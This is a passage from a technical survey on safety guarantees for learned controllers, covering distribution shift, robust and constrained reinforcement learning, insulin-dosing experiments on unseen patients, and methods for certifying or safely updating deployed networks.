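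Certifying a motorway model with 1,000 sections took 9 minutes and 151,001 simulator queries. The proof covers every inflow of traffic within a set range. Training a controller and a certificate for a network of 13,659 oscillators, laid out like a large power grid, took 13 minutes and 13,666 queries. On both systems, two older methods either ran out of memory or did not finish within 12 hours.

These numbers depend on the problem as well as the method. The query counts stay low only if the number of boxes does not grow with the dimension. In a traffic example with only two quantities and a one-step certificate, four boxes were not enough, and the final proof needed 103,000. Many robots are not monotone, and many, like the one on the path, can fail in opposite directions. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their experiments use systems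 that are already monotone.

### A proof about a model

This training takes place on a model of the system, so it harms nobody, but the proof applies only to that model. Shi and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known, and Alavi and colleagues rely on a simulator. Clement and colleagues train a network to imitate the system and verify the certificate against that network. Their safety theorem assumes that the network matches the system exactly throughout the certified region. They suggest adding a margin for the network's errors, but did not include one when they verified their certificates.

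Developers can account for a disturbance in the proof if they know its maximum size. The tutorial treats the disturbance as an extra input, and the verifier checks every combination of state and disturbance. Suppose wind can push the robot sideways by up to w metres at each step. In a region extending to 1.4 metres, the robot moves from the edge to 1.38 metres, so the certificate holds only if w is at most 0.02. In a region extending to 1 metre, which still contains every starting position, the robot moves from the edge to 0.9 metres, so w can be as large as 0.1. The largest region a developer can certify therefore often tolerates the least disturbance.

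*Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Li, Li and Chen, 2026) derives a similar limit for a run-time filter that uses a learned predictor to choose its settings. A filter that would be safe with perfect predictions can tolerate a prediction error no larger than its safety margin divided by its sensitivity to such errors.

Neither margin protects against a change larger than the developer allowed for, like the rain that doubled the car's stopping distance.

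Clement and colleagues' racing car shows how far a certified controller can fall short outside its model. The model ignores steering delay and treats the free space on either side of the car as constant. They then tested the car in a more realistic simulator, with a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, disturbed sensor readings and randomly placed obstacles. On its own, the certified controller collided in four of five runs, and an ordinary path-following controller collided in all five. The car avoided all collisions when the ordinary controller drove and a filter based on the certificate switched to the certified controller when necessary, 58 per cent of the time. The filtered car also avoided six obstacles on a real track it had not driven before. But the proof does not cover two additions to the filter, which predicted the car's position ahead to allow for the delay and braked whenever that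 prediction lay outside the certified region.

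## When deployment differs from training

The certified racing car collided in a more realistic simulator because its safety certificate was based on a simpler model. Every safety guarantee relies on assumptions about the conditions of use. A distribution shift can violate some of these assumptions but not others, so whether a guarantee still holds depends on what has changed.

### Inputs, dynamics and populations

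When the inputs change, the network receives readings unlike those in training, but the system responds to its actions as before. Examples include fog on a camera lens and a glucose sensor that reads 10 per cent too high. When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state has a different result, as when rain halves a car's braking force.

When the population changes, the system controls people or machines it did not train on. Each new patient has different dynamics, which no sensor measures directly. The patient's glucose readings may resemble those from training and give no sign that the policy's usual dose is too large for them.

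| Safety promise | Changed inputs | Changed dynamics | Changed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost stays within budget | The policy may choose actions whose cost nobody measured | The same actions may cost more | The training average may not describe the new patient |
| A filter keeps the system in the safe set | The filter misjudges the current state | The filter mispredicts the next state | One model may not fit everyone |
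| Exploration stays within its limit | The learner may wrongly place itself in a safe region | Old data mislead the model | The fallback policy may be unsafe for the new patient |
| The network's outputs stay within a proved range | The proof covers only inputs in the chosen region | The proof holds, but the output may no longer be safe | The proof holds, but the safe range may differ |
| A certificate keeps the whole system safe | Sensor errors must stay within the limits in the proof | The change must stay within the disturbance in the proof | The proof must cover every individual's dynamics |

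Only the proof about outputs is sure to hold when the dynamics change, because it does not depend on what happens after the output. For the same reason, it does little to establish safety. A proof that an insulin network never gives more than 5 units holds for every patient, but a dose within that limit that suits a large adult could be dangerous for a small child.

A system can exceed its cost limit in deployment even if every situation it meets there also occurred in training. Suppose a car has 0.001 expected collisions per trip by day and 0.02 by night. If a tenth of its training trips are at night, the average is about 0.003, well within a limit of 0.01. If half its trips are at night in deployment, the average rises to 0.0105, which exceeds the limit.

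### How far a small change can raise the cost

When the dynamics differ between training and use, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the rise in expected cost. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the transition probabilities in training and in use. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities of reaching any given set of next states.

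For a fixed policy, let V_train(s) and V_use(s) be the expected total cost from state s. If one step costs at most C_max, both lie between 0 and C_max/(1 − γ). Each equals the cost of the current step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other cancels the current cost and leaves

V_use(s) − V_train(s) = γ Σ (P_use − P_train) V_train + γ Σ P_use (V_use − V_train)

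where the sums run over the possible next states. The first term is at most γεC_max/(1 − γ), because the change moves at most ε of the probability from the cheapest states to the most expensive. If D is the largest difference between the two values in any state, the second term is at most γD. Therefore

D ≤ γεC_max/(1 − γ) + γD, which gives D ≤ γεC_max/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and C_max = 1, the bound is 99, while the highest possible cost, from failing at every step, is 100. A shift of one percentage point can therefore make a worst-case guarantee almost uninformative, even for a policy that had zero cost in training.

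The bound is looser than necessary. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it counts a fresh error of ε at every step, until the errors add up to more than the whole probability. They instead track how much the two systems still have in common. After t steps, at least (1 − ε)^t of the probability is the same in both, which gives

D ≤ C_max × [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ]

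For the same numbers, this bound is 49.7. Suppose a robot's gripper never jams in training, but in use it jams with probability 0.01 at each step, stays jammed, and then costs 1 per step. Its expected cost rises from 0 to exactly the bound, so no smaller bound is possible.

Most changes do much less harm because few lead to permanent failure, but a guarantee has to cover those that do. To keep the possible increase below 1, the probabilities would have to match to within about 1 in 10,000. Testing could hardly establish this, because an event that rare happens on average once in 10,000 tries of the same action in the same state.

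The bound also falls if the change affects only states that the policy seldom visits. If the probabilities differ by 0.01 in 1 per cent of visits, with visits discounted like the costs, and match in the rest, the bound drops from 99 to 0.99. However, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, explain that a policy trained in an imperfect simulator learns to visit the states where the simulator is wrong, because it can earn more simulated reward by exploiting the errors. A simulator that is 99 per cent accurate on average may still be wrong about one transition that the policy repeats constantly.

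Dann and colleagues therefore train the simulator against a policy that searches for the largest gaps between simulated and real results, and they collect more real data wherever it finds them. On continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered. But the search often leads to regions that a careful expert would avoid, so collecting data on a dangerous system would need its own safeguards.

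### Insulin policies on new patients

Kwon and colleagues measured how well safety limits hold when the patient population changes. Their simulator includes 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults, and three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes with and without one. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a meal or an extra dose of insulin.

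The researchers tested CPO, two Lagrangian methods and five related algorithms, with three random seeds each. Every algorithm trained a separate policy for each condition and age group, using one patient and 5 million steps, or about 48 years of simulated time. The policies then treated the other nine patients in the group for seven simulated days, without further learning.

| Algorithm | Time in range: training patient | Time in range: unseen patients | Risk index: training → unseen |
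|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 → 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 → 20.0 |

Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the risk index measures the clinical danger of low and high readings. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety requirements. Every algorithm except PCPO met both on average on the training patients, but none met either on the unseen patients. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for the seven that had met them. PCPO improved slightly on the unseen patients, but this doesn't show robustness because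 it had already failed in training.

These are clinical measures, whereas the algorithms limited a separate cost score. The test was also deliberately harsh, because Kwon and colleagues used a single training patient to represent a clinic with little data. A developer with 30 virtual patients could train on many of them. If the training patients happened to be easier to treat, some of the gap may not come from learning. Training a policy on each of the other patients would show how much of the gap comes from learning.

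### A filter that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter to the finished policies. The filter pairs the doses the policy favours with every meal size and uses a neural network to forecast glucose over the next two hours. If a forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the filter makes that action less likely but does not rule it out. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and pushes the policy towards recommending fast carbohydrates.

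The forecasting network contains several learned patterns of glucose change. For each new patient, a quick calculation on recent readings sets each pattern's weight, so the network needs no retraining.

The next table shows how the filter changed time in range and glucose variability, in percentage points. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, and a negative change in it is an improvement.

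| Algorithm | Type 1: time in range / variability | Type 2 with pump: time in range / variability | Type 2 without pump: time in range / variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 / −2.6 | +13.5 / −6.7 | +5.2 / −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 / −0.7 | +4.2 / +0.5 | +3.7 / −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 / −4.3 | +3.5 / −0.4 | +5.4 / −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 / −1.2 | +8.0 / 0.0 | +11.8 / −7.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 / −3.2 | +14.2 / −5.5 | +4.5 / +4.4 |
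| RCPO | +6.9 / −3.9 | +12.7 / −0.8 | +0.9 / +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 / −0.4 | +4.1 / −0.8 | +0.7 / +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 / −3.6 | +2.0 / −0.1 | +2.9 / −0.5 |

The filter helped most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where CPO reached 95 per cent time in range. Without a pump, three algorithms had little to moderate gains in time in range, and patients' glucose became 4 to 6 points more variable. Kwon and colleagues think this added variability probably comes from the meals the filter recommends when glucose runs low, which get the patient out of danger but make glucose rise suddenly. The researchers consider a small increase in variability acceptable if low readings and overall risk fall.

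A simpler filter with fixed thresholds and no forecasts often made things worse. For PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 diabetes, it cut low-glucose events from 13.3 to 3.5 per cent but raised high-glucose events from 2.0 to 14.2 per cent. The forecasting filter cut low-glucose events to 4.0 per cent and raised high-glucose events only to 2.4 per cent.

A theorem about the forecasting filter assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If the filter then permits only actions whose forecast stays above 70 + ε, glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The threshold of 80 allows for an ε of 10 mg/dL. But in one test on unseen data, the average forecast error was 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults. It was above 10 in five of the nine groups. The theorem guarantees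 little for these five groups unless nearly all the errors are underestimates. Adjusting the forecasts to each patient reduced the errors by only 1 to 10 per cent.

The main tests also assumed that patients follow every recommendation that passes the simulator's own safety checks. When patients followed only half of them, time in range with CPO and the filter fell from 83.4 to 80.8 per cent. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and that real use would first require clinical trials. Evaluation runs about 30 to 40 times slower with the filter, which matters less when decisions are five minutes apart than it would for a robot.

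### Training on many simulated variants

Developers can also prepare the policy for the shift during training. In domain randomisation, each simulated run uses different values for uncertain properties such as mass or friction, so the policy has to work across the whole range. This is easy to add to existing training programs, and simulators can run the variants in parallel.

With a cost limit, however, the usual version restricts only the average cost across the variants. If a policy has a cost of 5 in nine variants and 55 in the tenth, its average is 10, which meets a limit of 10. On a real robot that resembles the tenth variant, the policy's cost would be more than five times the limit. The real system may also differ from all the variants, for instance if it has a steering delay that none of them includes.

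*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested domain randomisation on a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot. On both machines, the policies met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality.

### Planning for the worst model

A stricter approach requires the policy to meet the limit in every plausible system. The developer defines an uncertainty set, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as all plausible transition probabilities, for example those consistent with past data. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives the version with constraints. In terms of reward and cost, it is

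maximise the lowest J_r over all models in the set, subject to J_c ≤ d for every model in the set

If the real system is in the set, its expected cost is within the budget, and its reward is at least the calculated worst-case value. This protection depends on the size of the set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) controls the size with one number, ρ, the largest allowed deviation from an estimated model. If ρ is too small, the set may exclude the real system, and if it is too large, the policy has to prepare for systems that do not exist. For example, a car that always allowed for wet-weather braking would keep twice the necessary distance from the wall on dry days.

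*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Researchers therefore often assume that the uncertainty for each state and action is independent of the rest. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting problem as a game in which one player picks the policy and an opponent picks the worst transition probabilities.

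Independence makes the opponent unrealistically strong. For a drone in uncertain wind, the opponent could choose a different wind at each position, always blowing towards the nearest obstacle. Real wind does not respond to the drone's policy. Among the policies with the best worst-case result, *Best-Effort Policies* selects one that no other policy dominates when conditions are less hostile. This recovers some performance without worsening the worst case.

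Cost limits add a further difficulty. The model that is worst for reward may not be worst for cost, so the algorithm has to guard against both (As et al.).

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

SPiDR keeps the convenience of domain randomisation but makes the cost limit more cautious. It rests on a bound for the cost on the real system:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average distance between simulated and real next states

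L is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. The distance between the simulated and real next states is a Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the simulated states would have to move to match the real ones. It suits robots better than total variation. If a simulated robot stops at exactly 1.00 metre and the real one at exactly 1.01, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, while the Wasserstein distance is one centimetre.

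Nobody can calculate the distance to the real system without real data, so SPiDR estimates it from how much the simulators disagree. At each step, the program

1. runs the policy's action in the current simulated variant;
2. runs the same action from the same state in several other variants;
3. adds up the variances of the predicted next states;
4. adds λ times this sum to the cost.

Suppose three variants predict that a fast car will stop after 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres. The variance is 0.01, so with λ = 20 the penalty is 0.2. If the car drives more slowly and the predictions are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 metres, the penalty is only 0.002. The policy therefore learns to prefer actions with predictable results.

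Any policy that meets the budget with a large enough penalty also meets it on the real system. The penalty is large enough only if λ is suitable and the real system is close to the simulated ones. If every simulated system omits the steering delay, their predictions will agree but be wrong. A large penalty also discourages actions that are safe but hard to simulate, and may leave no policy that meets the budget.

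In the real tests, SPiDR met the limit in five trials on the car and ten on the four-legged robot. On the car, it also performed better than plain randomisation, which often overshot the target. The four-legged robot completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an existing robust method used at its default settings, the robot succeeded in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. In three simulated walking tasks, eight extra variants were enough to stay within the limit, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

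### Margins that adapt during use

Instead of covering every possible system in training, a filter can work out which system it is controlling. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for simulated robots whose gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction vary between episodes. As in the glucose filter, the program predicts the next state by mixing learned patterns:

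predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + …

Each g is a network trained in advance. The program recalculates the weights b from recent movements, so they summarize the current robot. The policy receives them as an extra input.

The filter still needs a safety margin for prediction errors, and conformal prediction provides one. In its basic form, this method sorts past errors and uses one of the largest as the margin. With 99 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 centimetres, there is at least a 90 per cent probability that the next error will be no larger. This guarantee holds even if the prediction network is poor.

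Conformal prediction assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. A distribution shift breaks this assumption. For example, a margin based on the glucose forecasts for adults would be too small for children, because the forecast errors in type 1 diabetes were more than twice as large for children. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin as new errors arrive and is designed to keep the long-run failure rate close to the target. However, it can respond to a sudden change only after some large errors have occurred.

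The robot filter samples several actions from the policy and predicts how close each would come to a hazard. It subtracts the margin and picks from the safest actions that remain acceptable. If none is acceptable, it takes the one with the best score. The theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where δ is the failure rate of the prediction margin and ε̄ reflects how often the filter has no safe action to choose. With δ at 2 per cent, as in the experiments, the theorem allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000 even if a safe action always exists. If ε̄ is 1, the limit is 100 per cent and rules out nothing.

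In training, the robots' hidden values ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with extra obstacles. The filter, combined with a training term that discourages unsafe actions, gave a consistently good balance of reward and safety across the four tasks. CPO also had few violations but earned less reward, even though it received the true hidden values. The filter increased computing time per episode by 5 to 45 per cent. All tests ran in simulation, and the prediction networks learned from data collected earlier by another policy.

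### Proofs that cover natural changes

A proof that covers changed inputs, such as those caused by fog or a tilted lens, needs an input region that describes them. If the change has a simple formula, like the phase error in the radio network, a developer can write the region by hand. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduced a method for changes that have no such formula.

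A second network, called a generative model, learns from examples how the change alters an image. It takes the original image and a short list of numbers z that control the change, and produces an altered version. The verifier then joins this network to the classifier and tries to prove that

classifier(generator(image, z)) = correct label, for every z in a chosen range

A few numbers can thus describe a change to thousands of pixels, and the proof covers every image that the generator can make within the range. Changes that the generator never learned remain unverified. For example, if it was trained only on light fog, a proof for the whole range of z does not cover thick fog.

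*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the method can certify larger sets of changes than earlier techniques, but only for classifiers smaller than the popular image networks. It recommends inspecting the generated images and any counterexamples, since no proof can establish that the generator matches reality. The public test problems have also been simple. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a natural-shift benchmark of handwritten digits slanted by a generative model.

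### One problem or two?

Researchers disagree in practice about whether safety in training and robustness to shift need separate solutions. Robust constrained learning treats them as one problem. The designer must specify the plausible systems on which a cost limit has to hold, and training can then account for all of them. SPiDR's results support this view, because changing the training cost was enough to keep two real robots within their limits. SOOPER also stayed within its cost limit when researchers altered the dynamics after training its fallback.

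Dann and colleagues give a further reason to treat the two together. Training itself can make a shift more harmful by steering the policy towards the simulator's errors. They compare this with reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in a learned reward. If optimisation causes part of the problem, a developer can't fully solve it by adding protection after training.

The diabetes study is the best evidence for two problems. Seven algorithms did well on the training patients and failed on new ones, while PCPO failed on both, so a test of one kind of safety would not have revealed the other. The forecasting filter improved most policies without retraining them. It used the new patient's own readings, which did not exist during training. A fixed policy that was safe for every patient would have to dose for the most sensitive one, leaving others with high glucose.

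The better choice depends on what developers know before deployment. They can build a measured range of friction into training, but they can learn a particular patient's response to insulin only from that patient. A filter still cannot replace good training. The glucose filter did little for PCPO because it mostly reweighted the actions a poor policy proposed, and in the robot tests the filter worked best together with safer training. With either approach, developers should test safety separately on the training system and on shifted systems. If a shift goes beyond both the simulated variants and what the filter can infer, they may have to retrain the network.

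## Updating a network already in use

Developers usually retrain a deployed network because conditions have changed, for example when a clinic starts to treat a new group of patients. Retraining can also change how the network behaves in conditions it already handled safely, so an update can improve the network's performance in the new conditions and still make the system more dangerous.

### How an update undoes approved behaviour

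Retraining a network on some inputs can change its outputs for others, because the same parameters are used for both. Suppose a simple rule gives a + bt units of insulin for every 50 mg/dL of glucose above target, where t is 0 for patients with type 1 diabetes and 1 for those with type 2. A hospital approved the rule for type 1 patients with a = 1 and b = 0, but type 2 patients need 2 units. If the developer retrains the rule on type 2 patients alone, the error depends only on the sum a + b, so training raises both parameters equally and stops at a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The new rule gives type 2 patients the right dose but type 1 patients 50 per cent too much.

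Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on something new, can affect safety limits as well as skills. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on a series of changing tasks. A running robot modelled on a cheetah repeatedly lost a leg and got it back, while its speed limit stayed the same. A robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee. When the arm was trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the penalties it incurred for tipping the mug rose sharply as it moved from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They rose sharply again when it later returned to the button.

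A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on that parameter. EWC preserves old behaviour whether or not it was safe. Coursey and colleagues therefore also tested Safe EWC, which subtracts 5 points of reward per unit of cost. In the table, forgetting is the reward lost on returning to a task, relative to the reward gained by learning it.

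| Method | Cheetah: total cost | Cheetah: forgetting | Arm: success rate | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no cost limit | 7,368 | 0.24 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 0.24 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 496 | 0.59 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO with a PID Lagrangian penalty | 577 | 0.24 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 14% | 25,014 |

EWC alone did little to improve safety. Safe EWC had the lowest cost on the cheetah, but its costs varied so much between runs that its lead over CPO is uncertain, and on the arm it rarely finished the task. Coursey and colleagues also tried protecting parameters less if they had led to high costs. This barely reduced the cheetah's total cost, to 6,294, so letting a network forget unsafe behaviour does not teach it safe behaviour. Each learner also received a signal when the task changed, whereas a real system would often have to detect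 the change itself.

### Testing each candidate first

Since no training method here reliably preserves safety, a developer can test each retrained network before using it. The developer trains the network on one part of the data, tests it on the rest, and replaces the old network only if the test shows, with high confidence, that the new one meets the requirement. The test data have to be separate because training favours networks that do well on the training data, and they do well partly by luck.

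*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents such a gate for reinforcement learning. The user chooses the lowest acceptable performance and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below that level with probability at most δ. In 2019 Thomas and other colleagues extended the idea to a wider family, Seldonian algorithms, which let users set limits on other kinds of unwanted behaviour.

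Suppose a network sounds an alarm before a patient's glucose drops too low, and it may miss at most 5 per cent of these lows. The developer sets δ at 0.05 and holds back records of N = 2,000 independent lows. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score with a fixed range, states that with probability at least 1 − δ

true miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

With these numbers, the added margin is 2.7 percentage points.

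| Candidate | Lows missed | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2.0% | 4.7% | Replaces the old network |
| B | 60 | 3.0% | 5.7% | Rejected |

Candidate B may well be safe, but this test cannot show that it is. With only 500 lows, the margin would be 5.5 points, so even a candidate that missed nothing would fail. A test designed for yes-or-no outcomes uses the data better and would give B an upper bound of about 3.7 per cent. The developer has to choose the test before seeing the results, because trying several tests until one passes would make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass.

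The risk of an error accumulates with repeated updates. In an erratum to the 2015 paper, Thomas (2017) bounds the probability of an error over k rounds by kδ, up to a maximum of 1. With monthly updates and δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 60 per cent after a year. Keeping it at 5 per cent for the year requires a δ of about 0.004 for each test. The margin then grows to 3.7 points, and candidate A fails too.

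Recordings are enough to test an alarm because, in this example, the alarm does not change the patient's glucose. A dosing policy does, and the records contain only what happened under the old policy. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), gives a method for computing a lower bound on a new policy's expected return from data collected under other policies. The standard approach gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 10 recorded actions, that episode counts about 58 times. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate and make the bound very loose, so this kind of gate works best for small changes in policy. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on two toy control problems and on digital marketing data,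 where a bad policy would not injure anyone.

The gate also depends on future cases resembling the test data. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this requirement for changes in the mix of groups. Suppose the test shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the alarm misses at most 3 per cent of lows in adults and 10 per cent in children. If a tenth of the lows occur in children, the alarm misses at most 3.7 per cent overall. If the developer knows only that children's share of lows at a new clinic will be between 15 and 25 per cent, the worst case is 4.75 per cent, and the alarm still passes. If that share could reach 40 per cent, the worst case is 5.8 per cent, and the alarm does not pass.

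This is a simplified version of the method. The full version, described in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), accepts either exact proportions or ranges and returns no model if the test fails. The experiments tested fairness requirements on census records and university entrance exams. The method's models avoided bias after the mix changed, while those from existing methods did not. The method does not cover changes within a group, such as a new sensor that gives different readings for the same children.

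Rejecting a candidate leaves the old network in place, which is safe only if the new conditions haven't made that network dangerous. If they have, the developer needs a fallback policy or has to take the system out of use.

### A region of safe parameters

Instead of testing every update for damage to old behaviour, a developer can work out in advance how far the parameters may move. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a connected region T that contains the network's current parameters and satisfies

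expected error on the old task ≤ limit, for every set of parameters in T

They call this region a locally invariant domain. If an update leaves the region, the program projects it back by replacing it with the nearest point inside.

In the dosing example, suppose type 1 patients must get between 0.8 and 1.2 units. The region then allows any a from 0.8 to 1.2 and any b, because b has no effect on these patients. Retraining gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and projecting afterwards lowers a to 1.2. Type 2 patients would then get 1.7 units instead of the 2 they need. If the program projects after every training step, a stops at 1.2 while b keeps rising to 0.8, and type 2 patients get 2 units.

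The guarantee holds for any training algorithm and any new data, even maliciously chosen data, but it covers only the old task. The region in the example also contains a = 1 and b = 10, which would give type 2 patients 11 units instead of 2. Someone still has to test the new behaviour separately, for example with a statistical gate.

Once the new behaviour has passed, it can have its own region. If type 2 patients must get between 1.8 and 2.2 units, one suitable region has a between 1.1 and 1.3 and b between 0.7 and 0.9. Later updates must stay inside both regions, which leaves a between 1.1 and 1.2 and b between 0.7 and 0.9. Each new task can therefore narrow the range of values allowed for the next.

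For a real network, the program looks for a large box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. It uses interval bound propagation, with ranges for the parameters instead of the inputs, to bound the error of every network in the box. It then maximises

size of the box + λ × (limit − computed worst-case error)

As in Lagrangian training, λ rises while the worst-case error is over the limit. A separate check certifies the final box. The program can enlarge a box by widening the ranges of parameters that hardly matter, so the largest box is not always the most useful. In one test, the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early in the search. The program therefore saves boxes during the search, and the developer can later use whichever best suits the new data.

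The error limit applies to all future cases of the old task, but the program has only a sample of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add the Hoeffding margin to account for the difference. With 2,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the certified accuracy on the sample has to be at least 92.7 per cent to guarantee 90 per cent on future cases. This calculation requires an independent sample that was not used to choose the box. The guarantee covers only average accuracy, not accuracy in the most dangerous cases.

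The main experiments split the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs into five pairs of classes, which a network learned one pair at a time. The new method's average accuracy was generally competitive with that of EWC and similar methods, which give no guarantee. In the hardest version, the network had to distinguish between all the classes it had been trained on so far, and its accuracy on MNIST fell as the number of tasks grew. On CIFAR-10, only the last part of the network changed after the first task. When every task was to decide whether a picture showed an animal, but the pictures changed between tasks, the new method was more accurate than the others, although its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the others achieved.

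The language-model experiments covered hate speech and the sentiment of reviews in several languages. The classifiers kept useful guarantees on their original data, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new data. However, the language models stayed frozen and only converted text into numbers. Training changed a single layer on top, so these results don't show that developers can safely update a whole language model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that loose interval bounds may leave the early layers of deep networks almost no room to change.

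A safe region can also prevent the network from learning. In a two-task version of the hardest MNIST test, accuracy on the second pair of digits was only 20 per cent with the basic method. It rose to 73 per cent when the program used a little data from the second task to choose which parameters to leave free and held the other 82.5 per cent fixed. Without that data, the best result was 39 per cent. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

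### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

Sometimes the old task itself changes, because a state that used to be safe now counts as a failure. The robot on the domed path, for example, starts within 1 metre of the centre and has the barrier certificate |x| − 1.4. If someone leaves a box between 1.2 and 1.3 metres to the right, the certificate no longer holds, because it is negative where the box stands. The controller is still safe, since it never takes the robot that far out, and |x| − 1.1 is a valid new certificate. If the box is between 0.5 and 0.6 metres instead, a robot that starts at 0.7 metres hits it on the first step. The controller then has to change too, for example by holding the robot where it is.

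Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, automate such repairs. Their program draws a box-shaped region around the obstacle and leaves the controller and certificate unchanged everywhere else. Inside the region, it tries three steps in order:

1. Keep the controller, and recalculate only the last layer of the certificate network. The conditions are then linear, so a standard solver can handle them quickly.
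2. Adjust the controller and that last layer together.
3. Retrain both the controller and the certificate for this region.

The program checks the conditions on a grid, with margins that cover the states between grid points. A final check confirms that the certificate cannot turn positive as the system enters or leaves the region.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to four small simulated systems. Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Retraining the whole controller and certificate from scratch succeeded within two hours in only three cases, all with the first obstacle.

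| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, each later obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 to 15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 to 54 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28 to 29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 83 to 86 s |

In the three cases where retraining worked, repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2 per cent lower than the original controller's. Repair failed on all four systems when the region was 60 per cent of its default size, and it took longer with larger regions.

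Until the repair is finished, the system has no valid certificate, so it has to stop or rely on a filter. A filter could also handle the obstacle permanently, but it adds computing time to every run. On B1 with one obstacle, the filter used about 270 seconds over 200 runs, so the 68-second repair takes less time overall after about 50 runs. On the pendulum, this takes about 133 runs. Repair had a 100 per cent success rate in all 12 settings compared, while the filter reached 97 per cent in one, 99 in another and 100 in the rest. Lv and colleagues recommend repair for obstacles that stay in place and consider filters better suited to those that soon disappear.

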